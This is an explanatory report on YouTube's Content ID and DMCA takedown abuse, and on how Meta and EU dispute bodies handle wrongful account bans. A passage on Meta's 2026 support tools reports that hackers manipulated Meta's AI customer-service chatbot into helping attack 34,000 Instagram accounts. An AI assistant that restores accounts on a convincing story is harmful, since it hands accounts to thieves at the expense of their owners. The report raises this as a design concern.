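The best argument for Content ID is that it gives rights holders an alternative to takedowns. A record label that finds its song in a wedding video can collect the advertising revenue and leave the video up. Rights holders do this with over 90% of claims, and by December 2024 they had received more than $12 billion in advertising revenue through the system since its launch. YouTube had put the total at over $9 billion two years earlier, so they earned about $1.5 billion a year over those two years.

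Content ID claims also benefit uploaders who use music without a licence. Under ordinary copyright law, the owner could demand that YouTube remove the video, and the uploader would get a strike. With a claim, the video usually stays up and the channel stays in good standing. Some members of the Partner Program can share the revenue with the music publisher. If rights holders had to send a removal request for each of the 2.5 billion matches, YouTube would have to close a huge number of channels.

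This arrangement is much worse for someone who had a right to use the material. A critic who plays ten seconds of a song in an hour-long review may lose the revenue from the whole video. EFF argues that this moves money from independent creators to large media companies that could never have won it in court. It also reports that reviewers choose the shortest excerpts instead of the best ones, and re-edit their videos until the software stops claiming them. EFF based much of this on interviews with three established creators, so its evidence can't show how common the problem is. But YouTube's dispute figures wouldn't include any of these changes.

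The share of videos that stay online may also be lower than 90%, because YouTube blocks Shorts, its vertical videos, if they are between one and three minutes long and have an active claim, even when the claimant wanted to monetise or track them. YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims* says the uploader can remove the music or dispute the claim to get the video back. It isn't clear whether the figure for monetised claims includes these videos.

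Independent musicians benefit less from Content ID than the payments suggest. To get access, a company needs exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that people often upload to YouTube, so a small label may not qualify. At the end of 2023, more than 3 million channels could use a simpler tool that finds copies of their videos but doesn't automatically take the revenue. YouTube limits access to Content ID because one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. Opening it to more small labels would help them get paid, but YouTube would have to check many more files from companies it knows little about.

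## False copyright claims and notices

Only approved companies can use Content ID, but anyone can send YouTube a copyright removal request, also called a takedown notice. In October 2026, YouTube removed Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns, in response to such a notice. Gault (2026) reported in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* that a company founded the year before had claimed the five-year-old recording. The company, Media Nov Records, fills YouTube with AI-generated videos and sells a tool that sends takedown notices automatically, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). YouTube gave Shokin's channel a strike and rejected two appeals. When a reporter emailed Media Nov, it dropped the claim within minutes and said the video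 had received no views, although it had received 125,000.

The dates were a good reason to ask for evidence, though they didn't prove the claim false on their own, because a company can buy the rights to a recording made before it was founded. US law gives platforms little incentive to ask for that evidence.

### Notice and counter-notice under section 512

Section 512 of US copyright law, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), sets out how takedown notices work. It also protects platforms from damages they might otherwise have to pay for infringing videos that their users upload. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* lists the conditions for this protection. The platform must not know about the infringement, or must act quickly once it does. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the power to control. When it receives a valid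 notice, it must remove the material "expeditiously".

An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. Both documents need a signature, which can be electronic, but the law asks more of the uploader:

| | Takedown notice | Counter-notice |
|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | The copyrighted work and the material to remove | The removed material and where it appeared |
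| Contact details | Enough for the platform to reach the sender | Name, address and telephone number |
| Who must receive it | The platform | The platform, which forwards it to the sender of the notice |
| Statement about the material | A good-faith belief that nobody authorised its use | A good-faith belief, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake |
| Other statements | That the information is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner | That a US federal court can hear the case |
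| Effect | Prompt removal | Return after 10 to 14 business days, unless the sender of the notice sues |

The sender of a takedown notice risks perjury only for falsely claiming authority to act for the copyright owner. A song's owner who carelessly demands the removal of a lawful review therefore hasn't committed perjury. An uploader who disputes the removal, however, must swear to a good-faith belief that it resulted from a mistake or misidentification.

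A platform that follows the whole procedure owes no damages to the copyright owner for the upload or to the uploader for the removal.

Section 512 also requires platforms to have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing must pay the damages and legal costs of the people harmed. The same penalty applies to a false counter-notice.

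### How three notices can close a channel

The law doesn't say how many infringements make someone a repeat infringer, and YouTube chose its own limit of three strikes. In a court complaint, YouTube (2019) explained that a notice leads to a strike unless the uploader files a counter-notice, and that its terms allow it to close accounts over repeated "allegations" of infringement. YouTube can therefore close a channel without anyone establishing that any of its videos infringed copyright.

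Channel 781 News, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, posted short excerpts from a local television station's recordings of city government meetings. After the station sent three notices covering 15 videos, YouTube temporarily disabled the group's whole channel in September 2023, days before a local election, according to *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026) by EFF, which represents the group. Because the law allows the sender of a takedown notice at least 10 business days to sue, a counter-notice filed less than two weeks before an election probably won't bring a video back in time.

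YouTube could have checked the station's notices more carefully, but a platform that does so takes a risk for little reward. Suppose that ignoring a valid notice would cost a platform $10,000, while removing a lawful video would cost it $100 in lost advertising and complaints. By the cost rule for bans, the platform should remove the video if the notice has more than about a 1% chance of being valid. The uploader may lose thousands of dollars, but the platform doesn't pay for that. The platform's actual risk depends on when a service is liable for its users' infringement, which the Supreme Court considered in Cox v. Sony.

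Sending a takedown notice takes a few minutes on a web form, or almost no effort with software. To dispute it with a counter-notice, the uploader has to give a home address to a possibly hostile stranger and risk a lawsuit. In the second half of 2023, uploaders filed counter-notices against 7.5% of the removals requested through YouTube's public form. YouTube forwarded only 21% of all the counter-notices it received, because it rejects any that lack required details or don't explain the uploader's right to the material. "I gave credit to the copyright owner", for example, is not an accepted explanation.

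### Extortion, impersonation and sabotage

Some people have exploited these incentives. According to YouTube's complaint, Christopher Brady of Omaha, Nebraska, used false identities in January 2019 to send notices against two people who made Minecraft videos. Each got two strikes. One creator then received an anonymous message offering to cancel the strikes for $150 by PayPal or $75 in bitcoin, and threatening a third strike if the creator didn't pay. YouTube restored the videos and removed the strikes, but learned about the scheme only when the creators complained in public.

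That summer, Brady sent four notices against another YouTuber, whom he seems to have quarrelled with online. The YouTuber filed a counter-notice on 4 July, and YouTube gave Brady his home address, as the law requires. Six days later, the YouTuber announced that someone had "swatted" him, which means making a bogus emergency call to send armed police to an address. YouTube concluded from the timing that Brady was probably responsible, but the case settled before a court could rule on this. Brady agreed to pay $25,000 and apologised publicly, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Settles Lawsuit With Alleged DMCA Extortion Scammer for $25,000*. YouTube had traced at least 15 online identities to him.

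Bungie, the maker of the game Destiny 2, sent a takedown notice against a video that Nicholas Minor, a fan of the game, had posted eight years earlier. Minor thought the notice was fake and couldn't get any information from YouTube. He then posed as a Bungie employee and sent 96 notices, some of them against Bungie's own channel, according to *Bungie, Inc. v. Nicholas Minor* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024). He said he had wanted to draw attention to the lack of transparency in the takedown process. His notices showed how easily a stranger could impersonate a company, but they also caused other fans to lose their videos.

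Minor's Gmail address imitated the one on Bungie's real notices, according to TorrentFreak's *Bungie Files Lawsuit to Punish Senders of Fake Destiny DMCA Notices*. Bungie identified him partly because he had also filed a counter-notice containing his real name and address, TorrentFreak (2022) reported. Counter-notices must include these details under the same disclosure rule that put Brady's target in danger.

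The court found Minor liable in March 2024. He later agreed to an $8.1 million judgment, or $150,000 for each of 54 Bungie works, according to TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices*. Section 512 provides only for damages actually incurred, so the amount might have been much smaller if Minor had contested it.

In November 2023, Google sued two men in Vietnam over false copyright notices against rival T-shirt sellers (Google, 2023). Google alleged that they had used at least 65 accounts to target more than 117,000 web pages in its search results, and suspected them of targeting another half a million. The men claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk and Taylor Swift, and sometimes gave a company name such as "TESTTT". Google removed many of the pages before anyone noticed the fraud. One retailer lost over $5 million in revenue, and Google lost between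 $2 million and $3 million as a result.

The men never responded to the lawsuit. In September 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently banned them from sending false notices or opening Google accounts (*Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, 2024). The order awards no damages, and Google may find it hard to enforce against people in Vietnam who have already used dozens of false names.

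The most profitable fraud used Content ID instead of takedown notices. Jose Teran and Webster Batista falsely claimed more than 50,000 songs and collected about $23.4 million, according to *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, 2023). In a confession quoted in TorrentFreak's *Man Pleads Guilty to $23m YouTube Content ID Scam*, Batista said they had hired more than five people to find Latin music on YouTube that wasn't earning anyone money. Artists who had never received any royalties were unlikely to notice that theirs were missing.

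A federal court sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison and Batista to 46. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*, about 800 artists came forward, and the court ordered the two men to pay $3.37 million in restitution. That is about 14% of what they took.

### Five billion web addresses

Most copyright notices are more routine. Google Search received requests to remove over 5 billion web addresses in 2025, or about 14 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Link-Busters, a company that works for book publishers, reported 3.2 billion of them. Software finds the addresses and sends the requests, and Google probably processes most of them with software too.

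TorrentFreak's breakdown of Google's responses can't show how many of the requests were false:

| Google's response | Share of addresses | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from search results | 54% | Whether anyone checked the page, or its owner noticed the removal |
| Not in the index, so blocked in advance | 35% | What was on a page that Google had never visited |
| Already reported | 8% | Whether the earlier request was right |
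| No action | 3% | How many other mistakes Google failed to spot |

Google is good at refusing mistaken removal requests against well-known sites, such as Wikipedia and The New York Times, but small shops have less protection. Section 512's rules on notifying users and restoring material apply to what a platform stores for its users, not to search results. A shop owner may therefore learn that Google has removed a page from its search results only when customers stop coming.

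The totals also depend heavily on Link-Busters, which TorrentFreak says has a good record because it mostly targets pirate libraries. If all of its requests were right and 5% of everyone else's were wrong, 1.8% of all requests would be wrong, which is still 90 million web addresses.

### How often notices are wrong

Researchers have to compare notices with the material they target to find out how many are wrong. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a random sample from more than 108 million requests, most of them to Google Search. In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the material didn't match the work it allegedly infringed. The validity of another 28.4% was clearly questionable, for example because the material might have been fair use.

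Many of the notices that the study found questionable may have been justified, so it does not prove that almost a third of notices are false, as people sometimes claim. The sample is also more than ten years old. Link-Busters now sends most of the requests and has a narrow set of targets, so the error rate could be very different today.

YouTube checks notices before acting on them and publishes the results. In the second half of 2023, its reviewers rejected 6.17% of requests made through the public form as abuse, meaning a probable false claim of ownership. They rejected another 6.48% as invalid, for example because the complaint was about a trademark, and 0.42% because of fair use or a similar exception. The form's abuse rate was more than ten times that of YouTube's other removal tools, which fewer people can use.

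These figures include only the abuse that reviewers caught. Brady's notices would have counted as successful removals until his victims complained. YouTube also says that common abusers include competitors and people trying to hide criticism, who both have good reason to make their notices look genuine.

*Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) examines 135 videos in which YouTubers complained about copyright enforcement. The YouTubers criticised abuse of the manual tools nearly twice as often as automated claims, although automated claims are far more common. The people who make such videos aren't typical, but their priorities make sense because they can lose their channel over a notice.

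### ANI and the Indian YouTubers

Even a sender who owns the material can use strikes to demand more than it is worth. In May 2025, the Indian YouTuber Mohak Mangal accused the news agency ANI of extortion. He said it had issued strikes over clips of 9 to 11 seconds and demanded 4.8 million rupees (about $56,000) for a licence, BOOM reported. The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative outlet, described a similar demand, for at least 1.5 million rupees, made to a political commentator who had seven days to save his channel. The outlet also reported that ANI had charged YouTubers up to 4.5 million rupees a year, based on contracts the agency submitted to a court.

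ANI argues that Mangal earns money from footage it owns. It sued him for copyright infringement over ten videos and sought 5 million rupees, but the judge declined to bar him from re-uploading the videos during the case, according to Storyboard18's *Delhi Court issues notice to Mohak Mangal and Google*. *Delhi High Court Seeks ANI's Response On Mohak Mangal's Plea* (Thapliyal, 2025) reports that Mangal in turn asked the Delhi High Court to have his videos restored.

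ANI also has much stronger cases. In *Ani Media Pvt Ltd vs Rsy News & Anr* (2026), a Delhi High Court judge noted that another news outlet, which didn't defend itself, had reproduced all or much of ten ANI videos.

It is legally unclear whether a ten-second clip needs a licence, and ANI may be right that some do. But if a clip is worth $100 and the channel earns $60,000 a year, three strikes let the agency negotiate over the channel's income instead of the clip's value. In its lawsuit against the other outlet, ANI first asked for the deletion of all four of the outlet's channels, then dropped that request. On YouTube, three uncontested notices can close a channel without a judge considering whether closure is proportionate.

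YouTube says it can't decide who is right in such disputes. But The Reporters' Collective found at least one case in which YouTube asked ANI to consider fair use before it would act on a notice. YouTube says in its report that it sometimes does this, and that it leaves the video up if the claimant doesn't answer adequately. It could ask claimants to consider fair use whenever a notice would lead to a third strike.

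### Remedies and their cost to small rights holders

Identity checks would have made things harder for Brady and the T-shirt sellers, but they wouldn't stop a company that makes false claims under its own name, as Media Nov did. Official documents don't prove that a claim is valid either. According to the complaint in *Underwood v Coallier* (2025), a man registered a copyright in 2012 for what he called "translations" of Shakespeare's plays, then sent YouTube notices against videos of Shakespeare performances.

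Section 512 also lists what a notice must contain, so a platform that refuses a complete notice until the sender shows a passport may lose its protection. But platforms have more freedom over strikes. YouTube could take the video down at once but withhold the strike until it has checked the sender's identity and asked for some evidence of ownership. It withheld strikes for most automated removals in 2020. A musician with a genuine complaint would still get a quick removal, and Brady would have had much less to threaten people with.

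Refundable deposits would discourage mass fraud. At $20 per web address, the T-shirt sellers would have had to put down more than $2.3 million. But a musician who finds 200 pirated copies of an album would need $4,000, while a large news agency could easily afford the deposits. Requiring deposits only from senders who have repeatedly made false claims would be fairer, although someone with dozens of identities could avoid them. Either version would probably require Congress to change the law.

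Platforms can also give trusted senders faster tools. YouTube detected almost no abuse through the tool it reserves for companies that send many removal requests. But Teran and Batista got into Content ID through a company that already had access, so platforms need to keep checking samples of trusted senders' claims. Platforms also need enough staff to process requests from the public form quickly, because piracy can do the most harm in the first days after a release.

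The existing penalty for false notices rarely works. A plaintiff must prove that the sender knew the claim was false, a requirement that *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases*, a legal commentary, calls "typically insurmountable". Bungie could prove it because Minor had confessed. EFF reports that Channel 781 sued the television station and lost in 2026 because the court found that the employee who sent the notices sincerely believed the videos were infringing. The employee had read about fair use and watched a short YouTube video on it. The court held that the law doesn't require "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis". EFF plans to appeal.

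If the law required the sender's belief to be reasonable, companies would have to be more careful. But a photographer without a lawyer might be afraid to report real theft, because an honest mistake could mean paying the other side's legal fees. Congress could apply the stricter standard only to businesses that send thousands of notices a year. That would cover the automated senders, though it wouldn't have helped Channel 781, whose opponent sent only three notices.

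Congress could also let platforms withhold an uploader's address until the sender files a lawsuit. Senders need to know whom to sue, but a court could order the platform to disclose the address once a case begins. YouTube's figures for late 2023 imply that over 95% of the counter-notices it forwarded, each with the uploader's address, never led to a lawsuit.

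## Appeals, and what their results show about errors

Unlike YouTubers who send counter-notices, people who appeal against a ban on Facebook or Instagram often don't know what content is in dispute, who complained about it or roughly when it should be restored. In May 2025, Instagram banned a former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, saying he had broken its rules on child sexual exploitation. He spent a month appealing. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, a human moderator checked the case in June and decided that he had broken the rules. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and emailed him an apology saying he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Instagram banned him again, and this time Facebook did too.

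### What a working appeal needs

Ryan's appeal failed even though a person looked at it, so human review isn't enough. To correct wrongful bans reliably, a platform has to do six things:

1. Tell the user which rule they broke, and which post, message or linked account broke it. The only answer to a general accusation is a general denial.
2. Let the user explain and attach evidence, such as a licence or a doctor's letter.
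3. Give the decision to someone who didn't make the original one. If the same software scores the same picture again, it will probably produce the same score.
4. Decide by a deadline.
5. Keep the account's data until the appeal is over.
6. Undo everything that followed from the mistake, including strikes, bans on linked accounts, and the list entry or score that set off the ban.

The Oversight Board asked for the first two in its June 2026 decision. They are harder to provide in some cases. A platform can't send someone an alleged abuse image, but it can describe the picture and give the upload date. It can also identify a post without revealing which signals led its software to flag it, so a spammer would learn little from the explanation.

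A Content ID claim lapses if the claimant doesn't respond in time, but the same rule for child-abuse bans would let abusers back in whenever reviewers fell behind. If reviewers miss a deadline in those cases, the case could go to a senior reviewer instead.

A language model could decide some appeals. If it reads the user's explanation, it has more information than a classifier that saw only a picture, and it could correct an obvious mistake within minutes. Letting the model refuse appeals is riskier, so a platform could allow software to grant appeals against account closures but require a person to reject them.

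### The child exploitation bans of 2025

More than 500 people told the BBC in 2025 that Meta had wrongly banned them, many of them over alleged child sexual exploitation. Lucia, a 21-year-old from Texas who hopes to work in juvenile justice, lost her Instagram account for just over two weeks. Meta never told her which post was the problem. She could only guess that its software had mistaken her and a friend, also 21, for children because they were wearing bikini tops in a photo. If Meta had named that photo, she could have settled the matter by showing her own and her friend's identity cards.

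Meta accused other users of different violations. Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, lost access to his patient support groups for 12 days because Facebook said he had broken its cybersecurity rules. Yassmine Boussihmed, who has a dress shop in Eindhoven, lost the shop's Instagram account and its more than 5,000 followers under the "account integrity" policy, which Meta mainly uses against fake accounts.

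Instagram restored Boussihmed's shop account after the BBC sent Meta questions about it. Five minutes later, it suspended her personal account. It also banned Ryan again after restoring his account. Meta hasn't explained either case, but both are consistent with staff restoring an account without removing the faulty signal, which the next automatic check would detect again.

Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups, but denied a wider problem with accounts. Complaints continued into 2026. *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* (Knowles, 2026) describes four users who contacted a Chicago television station. One of them, Natalie Martinez, could no longer reach a support group for her daughter's diabetes. Some of the four got their pages back.

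#### Appeals that worked after a journalist called

Lucia got her account back about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with Meta's press office. An earlier BBC report, republished by RTC 89 FM, describes three people who got their accounts back shortly after journalists heard about their cases, although Meta had told them their bans were permanent.

A journalist usually can't see the evidence behind a ban, so an email from the BBC gives Meta little information that the user's own appeal didn't. When Meta reverses a ban after such an email, the most likely reason is that an employee looked at the case properly. These stories show that Meta could reverse a "permanent" ban within hours when it wanted to, but they can't show how often bans are wrong, because journalists choose sympathetic cases and Meta may have restored a few accounts just to avoid bad publicity.

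### More software and fewer staff in 2026

In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the assistant typically answers in under five seconds, can reset passwords and report impersonators, and makes it easier to see why a post came down and how to appeal. Most users who gave feedback were happy with it. For someone who has forgotten a password, this is probably much better than searching help pages.

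The same announcement set out the plan to give AI more of the enforcement work but keep "a key role" for people in appeals by users with disabled accounts. That could mean that a person decides every such appeal, or that a few people supervise software that does. A few months later, Meta laid off thousands of employees. The Next Web reports that some of them had been doing this work.

The New York Times published its investigation that July. Camille Hanson, the English teacher, had received a message saying that all her information would be "permanently deleted". According to Notebookcheck, Meta never told her which post had broken its rules on fraud. When she appealed, she therefore had no specific reason to contest, no second review and no assurance that Meta would keep her data.

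After hackers took over Athenia Rodney's accounts, she sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. Nothing worked until the Times contacted Meta. Meta also restored an influencer's account, banned him again days later over copyright, and then restored the account a second time.

More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals. Anyone can sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many bans were wrongful. People Over Platforms, a user group that launched a petition against Meta's account policies this year, also offers account recovery services, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of an investigation.

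Giving the support assistant more power to restore accounts might help people like Rodney, but it could also help thieves. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, including one that had belonged to the Obama White House. The assistant therefore needs a way to check who is asking before it restores an account, rather than relying on a convincing story.

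#### The Canadian cases

Jasmine Ault, the Toronto woman whose appeal Meta closed within minutes in September 2026, had stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal, according to SmarterArticles, which cites CBC's reporting. She told The Canadian Press, in a report published on CP24, that she couldn't even tell her contacts she hadn't blocked them. When the agency asked Meta about her case, the company pointed to a blog post about its support tools, including the AI assistant.

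CP24 also mentions a Toronto man who believes Meta closed his accounts because of his sexuality, which Meta denies. In Germany, Ströbele Romero reports that critics accuse the company of censorship because its bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. If Meta told each user which post had broken which rule, outsiders could start to test these suspicions, which Meta can't easily disprove without giving that information.

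Markus Giesler, a marketing professor at York University in Toronto, said a case like Ault's is about "platform accountability" and not customer service. The distinction is useful because a support assistant can be quick and polite without the authority to reopen a case.

### What Meta's 13% leaves out

Meta responded to the Times by claiming that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It blamed older tools for the five bans the newspaper had raised.

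If the 13% refers to mistakes per decision, the total can still go up. Suppose human staff make a million decisions and get 100,000 wrong. The new tools would get 87,000 wrong out of a million, but 130,500 wrong out of 1.5 million. Total mistakes rise once the number of decisions grows by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.15).

If the tools made only 10% more decisions, in line with the extra violations they catch, total mistakes would fall by about 4%. Meta hasn't said how many more decisions it expects. But it is extending the tools to many more languages, and software can easily check things that nobody had time to check before.

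The figure also doesn't show how many mistakes survive an appeal. The point about older tools may be a fair defence of the new software, but it only concerns the initial bans, not the appeals. Whichever tool banned Hanson, Meta then rejected her appeal and refused to review the ban again.

### Why the overturn rate isn't the error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the platform reverses. For example, if a platform bans a million accounts and 5% of the owners appeal, it receives 50,000 appeals. If it reverses 40% of the appealed bans, it knows of 20,000 mistakes.

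The other 950,000 owners never appealed. If their bans were wrong half as often, at a rate of 20%, there are another 190,000 mistakes that nobody has found. The total would be 210,000, more than ten times the known number. Appeals alone can't show whether that assumption is right:

| Share of the unappealed bans that are wrong | Mistakes nobody has found | Total mistakes | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
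| None | 0 | 20,000 | 2% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 29,500 | 3% |
| 20% | 190,000 | 210,000 | 21% |
| 40% | 380,000 | 400,000 | 40% |

The last row is unlikely because innocent people have more reason to appeal than bots do. The first row is also unlikely, since some innocent people miss the notice or give up. To find out which row is closest to the truth, the platform would have to review a random sample of the unappealed bans.

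The table also assumes that every appeal ends correctly. Ryan's first appeal would have counted as a correct ban.

An overturn rate depends as much on the appeals process as on the bans. If the platform in the example hid its appeal form so that only 10,000 people found it, and 4,000 of them won, the overturn rate would still be 40%. The number of known mistakes would fall by 80%, though the bans would be no more accurate. If the platform rejected every appeal automatically, its overturn rate would be zero. A high rate can therefore mean that a platform bans carelessly, that it reviews appeals honestly, or both.

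### Facebook's results in the EU

Meta (2025) published unusually detailed figures for Facebook in the EU, covering January to June 2025. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts, 97% of them automatically. It received 3.8 million appeals and restored about 862,000 accounts, an overturn rate of 23%.

This average combines very different decisions:

| What Facebook did | Decisions | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per 100 appeals |
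|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed accounts for account integrity | 106.3 million | 2.84 million | 557,000 | 20 |
| Closed accounts for other reasons | 2.4 million | 962,000 | 305,000 | 32 |
| Removed posts for child exploitation, abuse or nudity | 378,000 | 56,000 | 26,000 | 46 |
| Removed posts under the cybersecurity policy | 1.58 million | 41,000 | 39,000 | 94 |
| Removed posts for hateful conduct | 923,000 | 197,000 | 23,000 | 12 |

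Nearly all of the closures were for account integrity. Facebook restored only about one in 200 of those accounts, which fits with most of them being fake. It restored roughly one in eight of the accounts it closed for other reasons. This ratio is approximate because some appeals and restorations were for bans made before January, and a restoration doesn't always mean the ban was a mistake. Even so, 305,000 restored accounts in six months, on one service in one part of the world, is far more than journalists could raise with a press office.

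The child exploitation row covers posts, not accounts, so it doesn't give an error rate for bans like Ryan's. It is still worrying that nearly half of the appeals succeeded under a policy where people can lose their accounts.

Users appealed fewer than 3% of Facebook's cybersecurity removals but won 94% of those appeals. If the 1.5 million removals that users didn't appeal were wrong half as often, Facebook made more than 700,000 further mistakes. The true number could be much smaller, for example if one brief fault led to most of the appeals. The only way to find out is to check the removals that weren't appealed.

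Meta reports that 4.1% of automated removals on Facebook and Instagram are later restored, and calls this an approximate indicator of accuracy because "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". It also tracks how often users appeal each tool's decisions and how often they succeed. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may investigate, and staff recheck suspicious entries on the lists of forbidden material. Appeals are much better for detecting faults than for measuring an overall error rate, because a sudden run of successful appeals is hard to explain without a fault.

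Half of all complaints from account owners and people who had posted content on the two services were decided within 54 minutes. That speed is excellent for someone whose shop was wrongly closed, but someone whose appeal fails may wonder whether anyone read it.

#### The EU database and the Commission's total

The EU's public database of moderation decisions records each decision as the platform first made it but not the result of any appeal, so nobody can calculate an overturn rate from it. If platforms added the result of each appeal to the original record, researchers could compare overturn rates by rule, country and degree of automation.

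The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) comes closest to giving a figure for the whole EU. Users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. The Commission presents this as a success for users' rights, and it is one, since users got back almost 50 million posts and accounts. But the total combines deleted comments with closed accounts, and the 30%, like any overturn rate, excludes wrong decisions that nobody appealed.

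### Europe's independent dispute bodies

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Users generally pay nothing, and the platforms cover the costs. The decisions aren't binding, though platforms must engage with the process in good faith.

The Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026 and ruled against the platform in 88% of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). That figure is misleading as a measure of platform error, because in 7,378 cases, or 72% of the total, the platform never sent the disputed material. The Centre ruled for the user by default in those cases, without judging whether the platform had been right.

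The Centre reviewed the material in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59%. Most of those cases were about posts that someone wanted removed:

| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed on the merits | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| An account suspension | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| The removal of a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A decision to leave a post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |

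The Centre therefore found more fault with platforms for leaving harmful posts up than for removing harmless ones. People who dispute a decision for months aren't a random sample of users, so none of these percentages is an error rate. The first is especially unreliable because it rests on so few cases, and the platforms in effect chose them by deciding which evidence to send. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

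#### Why account bans end in defaults

Account suspensions quickly became the Centre's most common type of dispute. Users sent more than 14,000 requests about them, and over 5,000 of those requests fell within the Centre's scope. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases about Facebook and Instagram.

The Centre asks platforms for the last post that broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it, or send only the text of the user's profile. Some of this may be obstruction, but most of the suspended users were accused of breaking rules about accounts, and a ban for a linked device or suspicious logins may not involve a post. The platform would then have to send its account records, which may contain other people's data. According to Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, platforms, dispute bodies and regulators are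 now discussing common standards. Those standards should specify what evidence a platform must send when there is no post.

YouTube initially sent nothing either. It argued that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards required for sharing user data, as reported in *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun sending material. In a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, TikTok said it deals with the Centre through meetings and emails.

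Winning by default often changes nothing for the user, because the Centre can't make Meta restore an account and a default decision includes no reasoning that might persuade the company. The Centre also doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so someone in Rodney's or Ryan's position couldn't use it, even though such bans are among the most damaging.

The process can work when a platform takes part. In March 2025, a Romanian user disputed a TikTok suspension for hate speech. TikTok sent the post to the Centre in May, and the Centre found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok followed the Centre's recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike. But the case took months, and the Centre's average of 65 days is too slow for a business that depends on its account.

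#### User Rights and the other bodies

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares five of the nine certified dispute settlement bodies. Eder and Russo work for one of them, User Rights in Berlin. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded, and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. In disputes where the platform should have supplied the restricted content, User Rights had to decide 66% of cases on the basis of missing information.

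Platforms differ greatly in how often they follow User Rights' decisions. TikTok handled the disputed content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok and less than 7% of cases against Meta.

In 35.8% of completed cases, the platform corrected its decision after User Rights forwarded the user's explanation but before User Rights ruled. In many of these cases, apparently someone only had to read the explanation, which the platform could have done weeks earlier in its own appeals process without paying a fee.

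The bodies' fees are a reason to treat their figures with some caution. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reports that Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, which Meta funded, and now charges platforms. A body that earns money from disputes has a reason to attract more of them, and a reputation for siding with users might help. The best protection against this is to publish the reasoning behind decisions so that outsiders can check it. User Rights publishes anonymised decisions.

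### How users experience appeals

Much of what is known about banned users comes from journalists and public comments. HateAid (2025), a German group that supports victims of online abuse, tested the process more systematically. From April 2024 to July 2025, it reported illegal content to very large platforms, filed internal complaints when they refused to act and took some cases to dispute bodies. It found serious deficiencies in how platforms had implemented the new rules.

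HateAid mostly wanted content taken down, so its study offers little evidence about wrongful bans. It does suggest that being tough on abuse doesn't fully explain bad appeals processes, since victims of abuse have trouble with them too. The European Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Meta. Weatherbed reports that the Commission accused Facebook and Instagram of putting "confusing" obstacles in front of people who want to report illegal content or challenge a decision.

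Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quotes Michael McConnell of the Oversight Board, who wrote that banned users often can't appeal or find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable". EU law bans platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. A written question to the Commission in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) cites HateAid's study and asks how the Commission enforces this ban.

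### Spam in the appeals queue

Platforms reasonably object that if every banned account can demand a careful review, spammers and abusers will flood the queue and innocent people will wait longer. Spammers can write appeals with the same software they use to write posts, and abusers have good reason to keep appealing.

Facebook's figures support part of this argument. Three quarters of the appeals against Facebook's account closures in the EU concerned account integrity, and 80% of those failed. But owners appealed fewer than 3% of the account integrity closures, compared with about 40% of the others. Most operators of fake accounts apparently don't appeal, perhaps because it is easier to open another account. They might do so more if appeals succeeded more often.

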